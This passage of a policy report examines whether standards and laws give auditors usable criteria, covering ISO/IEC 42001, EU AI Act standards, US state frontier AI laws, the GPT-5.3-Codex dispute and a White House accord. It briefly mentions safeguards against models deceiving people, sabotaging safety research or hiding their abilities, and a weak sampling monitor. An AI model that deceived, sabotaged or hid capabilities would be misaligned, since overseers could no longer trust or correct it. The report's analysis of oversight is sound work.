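Because the limits were written down, investigators did not have to argue afterwards about how much leakage through the boundary was acceptable, and they could see that the rules did not require action on a worsening trend. The NRC's *Consolidated Recommendations* call for requirements that distinguish boundary leakage from other leakage, for action levels based on trends, and for a study of equipment that could detect leaks well below 1 gallon per minute.

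Davis-Besse prompted the NRC to revise its guide on how plants monitor leakage, and it issued the revision in May 2008. The NRC says it now instructs inspectors to verify that operators look for adverse trends in leakage indicators and respond properly to alarms. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*, operators must also examine crack-prone parts more closely, so they depend less on the leak rate to reveal a crack.

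### A certificate before a fire

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi killed 260 people, according to ECCHR, a human rights organisation. *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (Zaheer, 2012) reported that the Italian company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a voluntary labour standard, three weeks earlier. However the fire started, many workers died because they could not get out, which Clean Clothes Campaign, a garment workers' rights group, blames on bars on the exits and windows.

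RI&CA, RINA's subcontractor in Karachi, carried out the audit. Zaheer describes an SA8000 audit as an examination of a company's policies, procedures and documentation. RINA (2018) says that the audit had two stages and that SA8000 encourages companies to develop a management system for acceptable working practices. Such a standard deals with how an organisation sets, follows and reviews its own policies, and even good policies may not produce a safe building.

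None of this proves that the auditors looked only at paperwork. Their report would be the best evidence of what they checked. In Clean Clothes Campaign's *Complaint filed against Italian auditor for ignoring fatal flaws in garment factory*, campaigners called the report "deficient and incorrect" and urged RINA to publish it.

RINA maintains that the factory complied when it was audited, two months before the fire, and that conditions apparently changed afterwards. That is plausible for a locked door, which a manager can lock in seconds, but less so for bars on windows. Clean Clothes Campaign argues that the auditors should have found serious violations, including a build-up of flammable material. RINA replies that enforcing workplace safety rules is the job of the company first and the local authorities second.

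An audit of procedures can miss such dangers. In a hypothetical factory, the managers have a written evacuation plan, a trained fire officer and signed records of monthly drills, but an exit is locked during the night shift. Two auditors who read the documents would agree that the factory has a system for fire safety, so the requirement is checkable by the test of agreement used earlier. Neither auditor would learn about the locked exit unless someone arrived unannounced at night and tried the door.

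The fault at Ali Enterprises is harder to identify than in the other two cases. SA8000 was inadequate if a factory with barred exits could meet it. Otherwise, either the auditors missed the evidence or the managers changed the building after the audit. Local enforcement was also too weak to make the exits safe. A written standard should help investigators choose between these explanations, but they also need to know what the auditors recorded for each requirement.

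The standard did not lead to an agreed remedy either. Campaigners took their complaint to the Italian office that handles disputes under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. After months of mediation, RINA refused to sign an agreement that would have led to payments to the families and required it to improve its audits, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*. The problem may be wider than one audit. Clean Clothes Campaign says that auditing companies had assessed the factories at Rana Plaza in Bangladesh and declared them safe before the building collapsed in 2013, killing 1,134 workers.

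### Do written standards encourage box-ticking?

Critics of codified standards argue that people stop looking for danger once they have met the listed requirements. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant offers some support for this, since people there took reassurance from a leak rate below the limit even though there was rust on their filters.

After the Titanic sank, an MP who spoke for shipowners made a related argument against a "hard and fast" rule that every passenger ship must have lifeboats for all on board, stowed beside the launching gear (Hansard, 1912). He argued that so many heavy boats on the top deck could make some ships unstable, and that preventing sinkings was more important than providing for escape. Annual deaths on British merchant ships had fallen from about 2,000 to 700 in twenty years, which he credited partly to the freedom the government had given designers.

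The point about stability was serious, because a badly designed safety rule can create a new hazard. The fall in deaths is weaker evidence, since wireless, better routes and stronger ships could have reduced deaths under stricter rules too. A written rule can also allow exceptions. Mersey had recommended letting the Board of Trade modify the requirement for ships that could not practicably carry lifeboats for everyone, and the draft rules that the MP attacked included exemptions.

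The main reply to the critics is that judgment without written criteria also fails, but less visibly. The NRC had written limits on leakage at Davis-Besse, but no written guidance for deciding whether a plant should shut down. When FirstEnergy asked to keep the plant running, NRC staff borrowed guidance meant for licence amendments. They first decided that the plant did not meet several of the safety factors in that guidance, then let it keep running and gave no rationale for more than a year. GAO could not judge whether the decision was reasonable, because there were few records and no specific criteria to compare them with. It recommended that the NRC write guidance for such decisions, but the NRC disagreed.

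This difference in visibility also makes it hard to compare how often the two approaches fail. When a written standard fails, investigators can quote the rule and show what it missed. A bad decision based on someone's unrecorded judgment may never be recognized as a failure unless it ends in disaster. A collection of famous cases therefore tends to make written standards look worse than they are.

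A gap in a standard can go unrepaired even when it is visible. In 1887 a parliamentary committee recommended that passenger ships carry enough boats and other life-saving equipment for everyone on board. Anyone who read the 1894 table could see where it stopped, but the Board of Trade left it unchanged for 18 years.

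## Can ISO/IEC 42001 or Europe's AI standards serve as audit criteria?

Auditors can already check an AI company against an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, and several frontier developers hold certificates for it. Like the labour standard at the Karachi factory, it covers management systems, so an audit can show whether a developer manages risk in an orderly way, but not whether its models are safe. Europe is writing more detailed AI standards, but mainly for uses such as recruitment software rather than for the most capable general-purpose models.

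### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can apply it. Its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10.

| Clause | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| 4. Context | Decide which activities and AI systems the management system covers |
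| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
| 6. Planning | Plan how to assess and treat AI risks, and how to assess the effects of its AI systems on people and society |
| 7. Support | Provide money, competent staff and proper records |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the assessments and treatments it planned |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, run internal audits and have senior managers review the system |
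| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and keep improving the system |

According to its introduction, ISO/IEC 42001 "avoids specific guidance on management processes" (ISO/IEC, 2023). For that guidance, companies can draw on other standards, accepted frameworks and their own experience.

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls under nine objectives, on matters such as data, impact assessment, suppliers and the life cycle of an AI system. A company doesn't have to adopt them all. As Mohandas explains in a guide for Women in CyberSecurity, it must write a statement of applicability that justifies including or excluding each one. A company that only uses other firms' models, for example, might exclude some controls on model development. The auditor then tests the company against the main clauses and the controls it included, so two certified companies may have been tested on different controls.

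### How a certification audit works

The company sets the scope of its management system, assesses its risks, chooses its controls and runs the system long enough to produce records. It then hires a certification body, ideally one that a national accreditation body has approved. In stage 1 of the audit, the auditor reads the documents and decides whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, the auditor interviews staff and samples evidence that they do what the documents describe. The whole process takes six to twelve months, according to Explore Agentic, an online glossary.

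Suppose a company launched 20 products last year, and its policy requires a risk assessment before every launch. An auditor might pick five launches and ask for their assessments. If four of the 20 launches had none, a random sample of five would miss all four about 28% of the time. If the auditor finds that an assessment is missing, the company has to explain and correct the failure. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit each year.

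Since July 2025, certification bodies have had their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for bodies that certify management systems (ISO, 2025). BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) notes that auditors need specific competence criteria because the market is new. Like GAAS in financial auditing, ISO/IEC 42006 contains no criteria for judging the company being audited.

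The first certificates came before ISO/IEC 42006. KPMG Australia announced one in October 2024 and Amazon Web Services another that November, according to the compliance firm Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Drives Shift to Formal AI Governance*. Testing whether the new rules make certifiers more consistent would require two certifiers to audit the same company separately, as the two sets of raters did in the Australian nursing homes.

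### Which developers hold certificates?

CEPA, a think tank, lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as certified. The table gives the scope five of them have announced. It draws on Bright Defense for Amazon and Microsoft, Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* for Google, and Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement* for OpenAI.

| Company | Announced scope |
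|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | Four services, including Amazon Bedrock, through which customers use AI models |
| Anthropic | Its AI management system |
| Google | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app |
| Microsoft | Azure AI Foundry Models and Microsoft Security Copilot |
| OpenAI | Consumer and business AI products and models |

Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025 and publishes the certificate in its Trust Center. Anyone who relies on a certificate needs to check its scope, because a frontier safety framework can also apply to models that a company is still training or uses only internally. A certificate for a chatbot and a cloud service may not cover the laboratory where staff first test a model for dangerous abilities.

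### What an auditor can conclude

The controls on impact assessment call for a process that works out how an AI system could affect people and society. A hypothetical developer meets them by rating the likelihood and severity of each possible harm from 1 to 5, then multiplying the two ratings. It accepts any score up to 12 and requires extra safeguards above that. Before a launch, its staff consider whether the new model could help someone make a biological weapon. They rate the likelihood at 2 and the severity at 5. The resulting score of 10 requires no extra safeguards, so a manager approves the release.

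An auditor can confirm that the company has a written risk process, that trained staff followed it for the right model before the launch, and that the manager had the authority to sign. Two auditors with the same files should agree on all this.

They can't conclude that the risk is low enough. If staff had rated the likelihood 3 instead of 2, the score would have been 15 and the model would have needed more safeguards. An auditor could object if staff had no evidence for the 2, but the standard gives no method for finding the right number. It doesn't set the limit of 12 either. A more cautious developer with a limit of 8 would have had to add safeguards to the same model, and both developers could be eligible for a certificate.

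Whether ISO/IEC 42001 counts as suitable criteria depends on what the user needs to know. It is relevant for a customer checking that a supplier has someone in charge of AI risk, but incomplete for a government that wants to know whether a model could help to kill thousands of people. The COSO framework for financial controls is just as general, but auditors who use it can rely on GAAP to define an error. AI has no equivalent standard that defines an acceptable risk.

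### The case for using it as a base

The best argument for ISO/IEC 42001 is that it requires much of what a safety audit needs. An auditor can't check a developer's promises without records, named decision-makers and a history of what the company did about earlier failures. A certified company should have all three, along with an internal audit programme that an outside reviewer could use to decide where to look first.

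A developer could also write the commitments in its safety framework into the management system as extra controls. The certifier would then sample evidence on those commitments along with everything else. For example, a rule that staff must test the exact version of a model they release could become a control, with the version number and test result as its evidence. This would make adherence easier to check at little extra cost, since the standard shares its structure with the quality and information security standards that many companies already use.

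The arrangement would work only if the scope covered the teams that train and test frontier models and the certifier had people who understood the tests. Somebody else would still have to judge whether the commitments were adequate. Customers may also read too much into the certificate. CEPA calls it "AI's first global trust mark" but notes that it doesn't guarantee that nobody can misuse Anthropic's Claude.

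American companies can also use the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published in January 2023. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. Companies can get a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, whereas NIST's framework is voluntary guidance, according to the advisory site ISO 42001 Consultant. A company can use both, applying NIST's framework to assess the risks of a particular use of AI within an ISO management system. NIST publishes a table that matches their contents. A reviewer could use NIST's framework as criteria if a developer first specified which parts it promised to follow and what evidence would show that it had. Otherwise, two reviewers could choose different parts.

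### How a European standard gets legal force

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Some of its requirements are broad. For instance, a system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and two reviewers could disagree about what level is appropriate.

Harmonised standards should make these requirements more definite. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A system that meets the cited standard has a presumption of conformity. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, authorities must then prove that the system breaks the law. The presumption extends only to the requirements the standard covers, so a company that meets a standard on record-keeping gains no presumption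 about accuracy.

In May 2023 the Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, took on the work. Formed in 2021, it brings together experts from industry, universities and civil society. Commission officials attend its meetings but don't draft the standards. The committee missed its first two deadlines, in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026.

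The delay is probably due in part to the committee being unable to simply adopt existing international standards. ISO/IEC 42001 helps a company to use AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives", while the Act protects the public's health, safety and rights. The Commission concluded that the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the Act, and asked for a new standard on quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) records that JTC 21 also declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC. Experts from many countries then had to reach a consensus on new texts.

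In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the development of standards. Their members normally comment on a draft at a stage called the enquiry and later hold a formal vote. Under the new procedure, a draft that did well at the enquiry could skip the vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the measure as exceptional and temporary. When a draft skips the vote, comments from the enquiry can't be addressed until the next version, so the first edition may contain faults that someone has already pointed out.

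The quality management standard, EN 18286 (prEN 18286 in draft), was the first to be completed. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October after the Commission cited it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Providers of high-risk systems can use it to show that they meet Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. It therefore shares some of the limits of ISO/IEC 42001, since good documentation doesn't establish that a system is accurate or safe.

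ISO/IEC 42001 became a European standard in 2026, and SIST (2026), Slovenia's standards body, published the national version in May. European adoption alone brings no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, though a buyer could easily mistake ISO/IEC 42001 for a standard that does.

The table gives the latest known status of each item as of December 2026. The entries for unfinished standards come from a July data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), and the Parliament's October update.

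| Item | Position |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published in December 2023 and open to certification |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Published in July 2025 |
| EN 18286, quality management | Published in July 2026 and cited in October |
| prEN 18228, risk management | Draft, sent to members for enquiry in May 2026 |
| Standards on logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and datasets | Drafts in July 2026, still uncited in October |
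| Standards for general-purpose models | The Commission had not requested any by October 2026 |

### The postponement of high-risk duties

The delays forced the EU to postpone many of the high-risk duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, days before those duties were due to apply. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts.

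According to the regulation, compliance became more burdensome than expected because the standards, the national authorities and the arrangements for assessing conformity were all late. Finished standards alone would therefore not have made the original dates workable. As with sustainability reporting, the EU had set the duties and the dates before anyone had written the detailed criteria.

JTC 21's openness is also in dispute. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, examined how the Commission oversees the committee's work and how transparent and inclusive that work is. In November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). This affects auditors because the IAASB's presumption that a recognised body's criteria are suitable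 depends on a transparent procedure. Outsiders who can't see how a committee chose its wording can't tell whether the companies that must follow the standard have weakened it.

### Why frontier models rely on a code of practice

The AI Act regulates AI systems by their use and general-purpose models by their capabilities. If a company builds a tool for screening job applicants on top of a frontier model, the tool is a high-risk system and its provider can use the harmonised standards. The developer of the underlying model has separate duties, which are stricter if the model is capable enough to pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm across the EU. The Commission's 2023 request for standards covered only high-risk systems.

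For general-purpose models, the Commission points developers to a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter is for models with systemic risk. The Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but developers who follow it do not gain a presumption of conformity.

The Code is closer than ISO/IEC 42001 to what an auditor of frontier developers needs, because it covers the same risks as their safety frameworks. Only some of its measures are definite enough to audit against, as two measures from its commitment on responsibility for managing systemic risk illustrate.

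Measure 8.1 requires a developer to define and assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance about it. The developer must describe these assignments in its safety framework. An auditor can check which people or committees the framework names for each responsibility, then compare them with job descriptions and minutes. Two auditors should agree on whether the developer has assigned all four.

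Auditors might disagree on whether the allocation is real. Suppose the head of assurance reports to the executive who decides when to release models. One auditor might accept this because someone holds each responsibility, while another might object that the head of assurance can't freely criticise their own boss. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) finds that this measure needs clarification more than the commitment's other two. It interprets the wording in light of related law and the measure's purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and provides a detailed checklist. ASME's published interpretations give boiler inspectors similar guidance, although the Commission's checklist is only a recommendation.

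**Measure 8.3** requires a developer to promote a "healthy risk culture" and to take appropriate steps so that the people with those four responsibilities approach risk in a reasoned and balanced way. The Code suggests indicators such as whether anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns. If 70% of staff are comfortable, one auditor might regard the culture as healthy, while another might worry that the other 30% includes most of the safety team. The measure sets no pass mark, and any fixed one would tempt managers to influence the answers.

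Judged by whether auditors would agree, the first measure is mostly ready to audit and the second is not, though it may still be useful. Australia's nursing-home inspectors mostly agreed about whether homes had a "homelike environment", which sounds just as vague, but they discussed the evidence for every standard. Auditors of risk culture would probably also need to discuss the evidence, and to keep a shared record of past decisions.

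Neither measure determines how much risk is too much. The Code elsewhere requires developers to set and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. An auditor can check that the justification exists and that the developer applied the criteria, but has no common limit to compare the criteria with.

### The AI Office's powers

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The rules for these models have applied since August 2025 but became enforceable only on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

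These powers could compensate for some of the Code's vagueness. A certifier depends on its client for access and income, while the AI Office can compel a developer to answer and doesn't rely on the developer for income. The Office can examine the model as well as the paperwork, which might reveal that a developer followed its own process and still underestimated a danger.

The Code's wording still matters because the Commission has said it will focus on whether developers that signed the Code follow it. If a developer disputes a finding about its risk culture, the Commission would have to defend its interpretation of "risk culture", perhaps in court. Developers that have not signed must show by other means that they meet the Act's requirements, and the AI Office has to judge each developer's methods without a harmonised standard for comparison.

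## What do AI safety frameworks and laws give an auditor to test today?

In the United States, an auditor who examines a frontier AI developer must work mostly from rules the developer wrote. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but these laws let each developer decide which capabilities are dangerous and which safeguards are enough. Europe's Code of Practice largely does the same. In September 2026, six companies also signed an accord with the White House that promises outside audits. An auditor could test some of these commitments now with little more than dated documents, but developers and their critics already disagree about what other commitments mean.

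### Four kinds of commitment

The table gives one example of each kind of commitment. The examples come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the White House accord, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length.

| Kind | Example | What an auditor could check |
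|---|---|---|
| Dated or countable act | Publish a changed framework, with a justification, "within 30 days" (Illinois) | The dates of the change and of publication |
| Procedure | Put each new model through testing and internal review (OpenAI) | Test logs, minutes and the order of events |
| Capability threshold | Apply stronger safeguards once a model reaches "High" in cybersecurity (OpenAI) | The scores, and whether the tests were hard enough to reveal the ability |
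| Judgment | Have "robust internal controls" (the accord) | Whether someone made the judgment and recorded the reasons |

Auditors have the least room to disagree about acts that can be dated or counted, although a number can depend on an estimate. Anthropic's 2024 policy, for example, called for a full assessment once a model had four times the effective computing power of the last one assessed, or once six months' worth of further improvements had built up. Effective computing power accounts for better training methods as well as more computing, so two auditors could calculate different multiples from the same records.

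An auditor can check a procedure by following one model through it, as a financial auditor follows one payment. The records should show which version staff tested, what the reviewers saw, and whether they gave their advice before the release.

Thresholds are harder to audit because a test can miss an ability the model has. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and tries to test early enough to get a warning before a model reaches one. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, one way for a model to count as High in cybersecurity is to automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish. An auditor would have to decide which targets are well defended and whether the testers drew out the model's full ability.

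A developer can avoid some of this difficulty by assuming that its model has reached a risk threshold. OpenAI treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity although it said "We do not have definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold. An auditor can then check the safeguards without first settling whether the model's score was high enough.

Whether the safeguards are good enough is a matter of judgment. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework forbids the release of a High model until the company has put safeguards in place, and names as one option a trusted access programme, which reserves the riskiest capabilities for approved users. An auditor can check whether the programme was running on the day of release, but would need an outside benchmark to say how many attackers it would stop.

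### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, about a month after California's SB 53 made safety frameworks binding on the companies that publish them. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, soon alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore the law. Nolan (2026) reports both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

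The framework requires special safeguards to prevent models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model's ability to work by itself for long periods. It had explained this in the system card, the safety report it published with the model. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

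Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. It also doubted the finding on autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

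The two sides therefore disagree about what the rule means and about what the model can do. If the safeguards were missing, as the Midas Project alleged, the possible verdicts are:

| What triggers the safeguards | The model has long-range autonomy | The model lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| High cybersecurity risk alone | Breach | Breach |
| High cybersecurity risk and long-range autonomy together | Breach | No breach |

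OpenAI complied only if it is right on both points, and an auditor with full access to its files might still not be able to settle either. A boiler inspector who finds the code unclear can ask ASME for an interpretation, but the only official interpretation of this clause came from OpenAI, the company under review, in a document released with the model. Earlier drafts or internal emails might show what the clause was meant to require, if OpenAI kept them.

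OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for autonomy and was relying on proxies while it developed better ones. Although it lacked definitive evidence in both cases, it assumed that the model had reached the cybersecurity threshold but did not assume that the model was autonomous. Both decisions may have been reasonable, because the proxy tests provided some evidence. But an auditor could not call either one a breach without a rule for what the company must assume when its tests are inconclusive.

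The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company need only "adopt a voluntary safety plan" of its choice, be honest about it, and change it when necessary instead of breaking it.

### Who can change the criteria?

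Developers change their frameworks, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with any one model. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, saying it would deal with persuasion through its rules on model behaviour and product use. Under the same revision, OpenAI could relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to acknowledge the change publicly and satisfy itself that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

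Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it withdrew its pledge that, whatever its competitors did, it would hold back models until it had adequate safeguards. It argued that the world could end up less safe if a careful developer paused while others continued. That argument may be correct, and a framework that never changed would eventually become outdated, as the lifeboat table of 1894 did. But neither company needed a regulator's approval for its change, whereas a nuclear plant's operator would have.

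The Illinois Act allows this arrangement and makes it more visible. From 2028, a large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it materially modifies the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Act sets no standard for the justification and gives no official the power to reject the change.

Suppose a developer drops a required test on 1 March, releases a model without it on 10 March, and publishes the new framework on 30 March. The developer seems to have met the deadline, but nobody outside the company could have known on 10 March which rules applied. An auditor would need dated minutes or a version history to establish that the company changed the rule before the release.

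### The three state laws

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws follow the same core template. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table draws on a comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

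| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| Who writes the framework | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
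| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

All three define catastrophic risk in nearly the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Legislators set numerical thresholds for which companies must comply and how large a disaster counts, but not for how likely such a disaster may be before a developer has to act. The developer's own framework sets that threshold, as a number or in some other form.

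California and New York also require developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins points out that this requires developers to describe their own policy, not to have an audit.

Two California bills from the 2025–26 session took other approaches. As introduced, SB 813 would have the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, using criteria written largely by those bodies. Certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and rules on their conduct, which would help decide who may audit but not the criteria they should use.

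### What will Illinois auditors check?

Illinois's SB 315 is the first American law to require independent audits of frontier developers. It passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), though Latham & Watkins gives the date as 7 July.

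Each year a large developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with section 10 of the Act. That section requires the developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, so a developer that doesn't follow its own framework breaks the law. The section also contains several duties that are easy to test. For example, the developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of models.

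The duty to report critical safety incidents is in section 15, and whistleblower protections are in section 20. The compulsory audit therefore doesn't cover the 72-hour deadline, one of the most exact rules in the Act.

The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, such as its capability thresholds, safeguards and the security of unreleased models. The first is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". This could eventually bring outside criteria into the audit, but for now there are few such standards for frontier models, and the Act doesn't specify which ones a developer must adopt.

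Another of the ten is how the developer reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before it deploys a model. An auditor can check adherence by confirming that this review took place and followed the framework. The Illinois Act does not require the auditor's own opinion on whether the safeguards are adequate, and leaves that judgment to the developer.

### Substantial compliance and "generally accepted" standards

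The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe and explain any material deviations. The Act defines neither term. Suppose a developer promised to test every model before release and tested 19 out of 20. One auditor might call that substantial compliance, while another might object that the untested model was the most capable. Financial auditors face similar questions, but they can usually start from a sum of money, such as the $5 million in the earlier payments example.

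The report must also contain "a detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. Sarbanes-Oxley auditors use a recognised framework and a common scale for grading flaws. SB 315 provides neither, so one auditor could report a flaw as a "material deviation" when another would only make a minor recommendation about it.

The Act requires auditors to work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" (GAAS) refers to a specific set of standards. An auditor of an AI developer could follow the ones on training, independence, planning and evidence. But two of the original ten concern whether a company's accounts follow generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), and AI safety has no equivalent of GAAP. The Act doesn't specify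 whether it means GAAS, a general assurance standard such as ISAE 3000, or standards that AI auditors have yet to write.

The SEC did much the same in 1941, when GAAS had no official text. But the accounting profession already had customary procedures, an examination and thousands of practitioners, while AI auditors have much less shared practice.

The Act also doesn't specify whether the auditor must give reasonable or limited assurance. The word "audit" and the reference to auditing standards suggest reasonable assurance. But the report need only contain "a description of whether" the developer complied, which could allow a much more cautious conclusion.

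### Who can be an auditor, and what can they see?

The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety, but does not need a licence or an examination. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of candidates at first, because financial auditors may lack the technical knowledge and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or enough independence.

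Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but can't make the fee depend on the findings. It is unclear whether these rules exclude a firm that earns consulting fees from the same developer. At a minimum, the audit report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the staff involved and describe how the auditor manages them.

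The developer must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. To protect trade secrets or security, the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

Those restrictions could make an audit hard to review afterwards. The PCAOB finds weak financial audits by reading the auditors' files. If an AI auditor can't keep copies or full notes, a second reviewer would have to ask the developer for the evidence again. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is in use plus five years, but the Act contains no similar duty to keep the evidence behind the report. The Act also doesn't create a body like the PCAOB to inspect the auditors.

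Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer must also describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows. The report must include the auditor's methods, the kind of information reviewed and any material deviations, so the public learns more from it than from a certificate.

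Only the attorney general can sue. The penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue threshold above which the rule applies. The Act excuses a false statement about compliance if it was reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow the framework. So a developer in OpenAI's position could honestly believe it had complied and still be liable if a court read the clause differently.

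The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first meets the size tests, whichever is later. The duty to have a framework under the Act starts on the same day, so an auditor who began work that January would have almost no conduct under it to examine. The Act requires a developer to hire an auditor every year but sets no deadline for finishing the audit.

### The White House accord

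The accord will bring auditors in sooner. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, it describes four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
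2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator makes an independent assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The commitments are voluntary, though Trump called them "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as formalising industry self-regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

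The accord, as quoted by Free Press Journal, requires the outside auditor to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The company decides what they are intended to do, so it sets the criteria. The wording clearly covers whether a control works as designed, but it is unclear whether it covers the quality of the design. If a company intends to scan one conversation in a thousand for signs of a cyberattack, and does so reliably, the control is operating as intended even if it misses most attacks. An auditor could criticise the design under the accord's call for "robust" controls, but would have to define "robust".

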